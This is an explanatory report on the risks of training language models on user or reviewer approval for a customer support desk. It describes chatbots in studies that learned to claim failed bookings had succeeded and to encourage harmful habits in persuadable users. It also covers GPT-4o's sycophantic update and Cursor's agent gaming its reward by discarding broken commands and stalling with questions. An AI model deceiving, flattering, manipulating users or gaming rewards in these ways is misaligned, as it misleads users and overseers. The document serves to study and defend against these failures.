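*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines training on feedback from users instead of paid evaluators. The researchers had language models play the users and rate a chatbot's replies. They trained the chatbot on the ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process. Carroll also worked on the critique of Wen and colleagues, which accepts that rewarding feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

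In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. It had been safety-trained and almost never behaved badly at the start, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

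In another setting, users asked a chatbot for support with personal problems, and only some of them rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage those habits in them while giving everyone else sensible advice. Each user's background included personality traits that hinted at how persuadable they were, but the result didn't depend on that particular hint.

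These results come from simulated people, in settings the researchers chose because they expected trouble. They are good evidence that a model can find a small weakness during training, but they don't show how common such weaknesses are among a desk's staff. Williams and colleagues also note that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its work, so it can't adapt to one person. A desk can keep that protection by leaving the reviewer's name out of the drafting model's context. It is lost if one careless reviewer handles every warranty reply, because the topic then identifies the reviewer.

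### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training on user feedback has also gone wrong in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the product's underlying model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

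The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It calls this an early assessment and didn't publish a test that isolates the ratings, so the ratings probably contributed but haven't been shown to be the only cause.

Before the release, offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update because of the positive signals from users. The same kind of signal had helped train the model, so it was poor evidence that training had gone well. A support desk would make the same mistake if it trained a model on approvals and then justified it by its higher approval rate.

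### The case that such training works

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its models on what programmers accept. Its Tab feature suggests the next edit as a programmer types and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) contrasts two ways of showing fewer bad suggestions. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a competing tool, reportedly used a separate classifier that scored the situation from 11 features and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead rewarded its model when programmers accepted a suggestion, so that the model itself would stop making suggestions they didn't want.

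In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Making a suggestion therefore increases the expected reward only when programmers would accept it more than 25% of the time. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

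The calculation behind this training is correct only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor repeatedly releases a new version, collects reactions and trains again. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles 400 million requests a day, or nearly 280,000 a minute, though not every request leads to a suggestion. A desk with 1,000 drafts a week would need more than five years to produce as many drafts as Tab handles requests in a minute.

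The new model makes 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. If they had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions before (an invented figure), they would now accept about 303 of 790. The number of accepted suggestions barely changes, while the number of unwanted ones falls from 700 to 487. This is a convincing use of acceptance as a reward, because an unwanted interruption is harmful in itself and the programmer is the right judge of whether it was unwanted. The figures don't show whether the accepted code was correct.

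Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe similar training for Cursor's coding agent, with a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison with real users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. Cursor also disclosed two ways in which training had exploited the reward:

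- The software discarded examples in which the agent issued a broken command, so breaking a command on a hard task avoided a penalty. Cursor began counting these examples as failures.
- The agent earned no penalty for code it didn't write, so it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor noticed the falling number of edits and changed the reward.

A desk that left out drafts with no decision, or gave them a neutral reward, could run into the same trouble.

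Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than an artificial test, because they are trying to get something done. That is plausible for code, where a programmer often finds out within the hour that something doesn't work, but less so for the lamp customer, who would have paid the postage and never known. Gaming also happens without human feedback. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* reports unexpected cases of it where the reward came from automatic tests on artificial tasks.

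### A rewriter that removes only the visible faults

A rewriter trained on edit pairs learns to repair the faults that reviewers correct. It gets no reward for approval, so it has no incentive to invent persuasive faults, but it can make existing ones harder to catch. Suppose that 30 of the 150 plainly faulty drafts per 1,000 also misquote a warranty term. Reviewers who stop one of these drafts because of the obvious fault check the whole reply and find the other. Now a rewriter repairs every obvious fault, damages nothing and leaves the warranty terms alone:

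| Per 1,000 drafts | Without the rewriter | With the rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| Only an obvious fault | 120 | 0 |
| An obvious fault and a hidden one | 30 | 0 |
| Only a hidden fault | 50 | 80 |
| Faulty replies that reviewers approve | 94 | 78 |
| Approved replies with a hidden fault | 58 | 78 |

The desk sends fewer faulty replies overall, but 20 more with a hidden fault. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of fault does. If the obvious faults were clumsy greetings and the hidden ones made customers miss out on a repair, the rewriter has made things worse. Showing the reviewer what the rewriter changed would help a little, because an obvious fault is a useful warning even after the rewriter has fixed it.

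If the developer then trains the rewriter with approval as its reward, the rewriter is under the same pressure as the drafting model. It could increase its reward by replacing a marked gap with a plausible date.

### Limits on drift

Most training of this kind penalises drift from the original model. With a reward r and a penalty of strength β, the ideal result of training is a model that writes each reply with a probability proportional to:

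original probability × e^(r / β)

For the three kinds of draft in the example, with predicted approval as r, the formula gives:

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Faulty drafts | Approved by reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20% | 85.4% |
| 0.10 | 8% | 95.2% |
| 0.03 | 15% | 95.4% |
| 0.01 | 56% | 96.7% |

A strong penalty works well here. Plain faults score far below sound drafts, so even cautious training removes them, while the advantage of persuasive faults is too small to matter much. But approval keeps rising as the penalty weakens and the faults multiply, so the desk can't use approval to choose β and needs a separate count of faults.

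Meta's results are the closest thing to a field test. Han and colleagues used a drift penalty throughout, together with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and varied the weight on hearts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The penalty alone didn't prevent the gaming. At the lower weight, the researchers saw no repeated goodbyes, but the share of messages with "bye" still nearly tripled. They found that trying several weights was an effective way to limit the problem, and they suggest rewarding hearts only for replies that already score well on helpfulness. A support desk could similarly reward approval only when a reply passes a check against the policy.

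### Rewards from later outcomes

Cursor checks whether an edit is still in the code later, and an edit that only looks good at first is less likely to pass that check. A support desk could similarly give a reward of 1 only if the reviewer approved the reply and the customer didn't write again about the same problem within two weeks.

If 2% of customers write again after a sound reply, sound drafts earn 0.95 × 0.98, or 0.931, on average. Drafts with persuasive faults earn less than that only if more than 5% of the customers who receive one write again. Well over 5% would write again about an invented shipping date, since customers notice when a parcel doesn't come. Fewer than 5% might write again about misquoted warranty terms, in which case the new reward would still favour those drafts.

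Outcome measures can also reward bad replies. Promising every customer a refund would produce very few complaints, so a support desk that scored replies by complaints would have to subtract the cost of the refunds from the score.

### Tests and reviews outside the training loop

A developer can keep a set of customer questions out of training and have experts check the new model's answers to them, with the policy open and no time limit. Old labels can't be reused because the new model writes new replies. About 100 answers would be enough to detect a rise in persuasive faults from 5% to 34%. Reliably detecting a rise from 5% to 8% would take about 1,050 answers from each model, or nearly 90 hours of checking per model at five minutes an answer.

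The test questions should come from requests the desk itself receives. General tests for flattery and toxic language often detected no problems in the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained. Mixing general safety examples into the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. A developer who uses one set of questions to pick the best of 20 models has begun to train on that set, and should keep a second set for the final decision.

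Carefully reviewing the drafts with the highest predicted approval takes less time than looking for faults through random audits, which cover all drafts, because persuasive faults are concentrated among the highest-scoring ones. If a third of the top-scoring drafts were faulty, 20 careful checks would have about a 0.03% chance of finding no faults and would take less than two hours. Ordinary reviewers working at their usual speed can't do these checks, because they are assumed to approve 98% of these drafts.

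The results can also improve the reward. In the example, the classifier's prediction for persuasive faults only has to fall from 0.98 to just under 0.95 for sound drafts to win nearly every time. Wen and colleagues found some support for this. When they used true correctness as the reward, correctness improved, and the model misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong.

One round of correction may not be enough, though. Williams and colleagues had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking test, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead steered people away from booking, which was harder to detect. A desk that corrects its classifier for invented shipping dates should therefore check the top-scoring drafts again for new faults after the next round of training.
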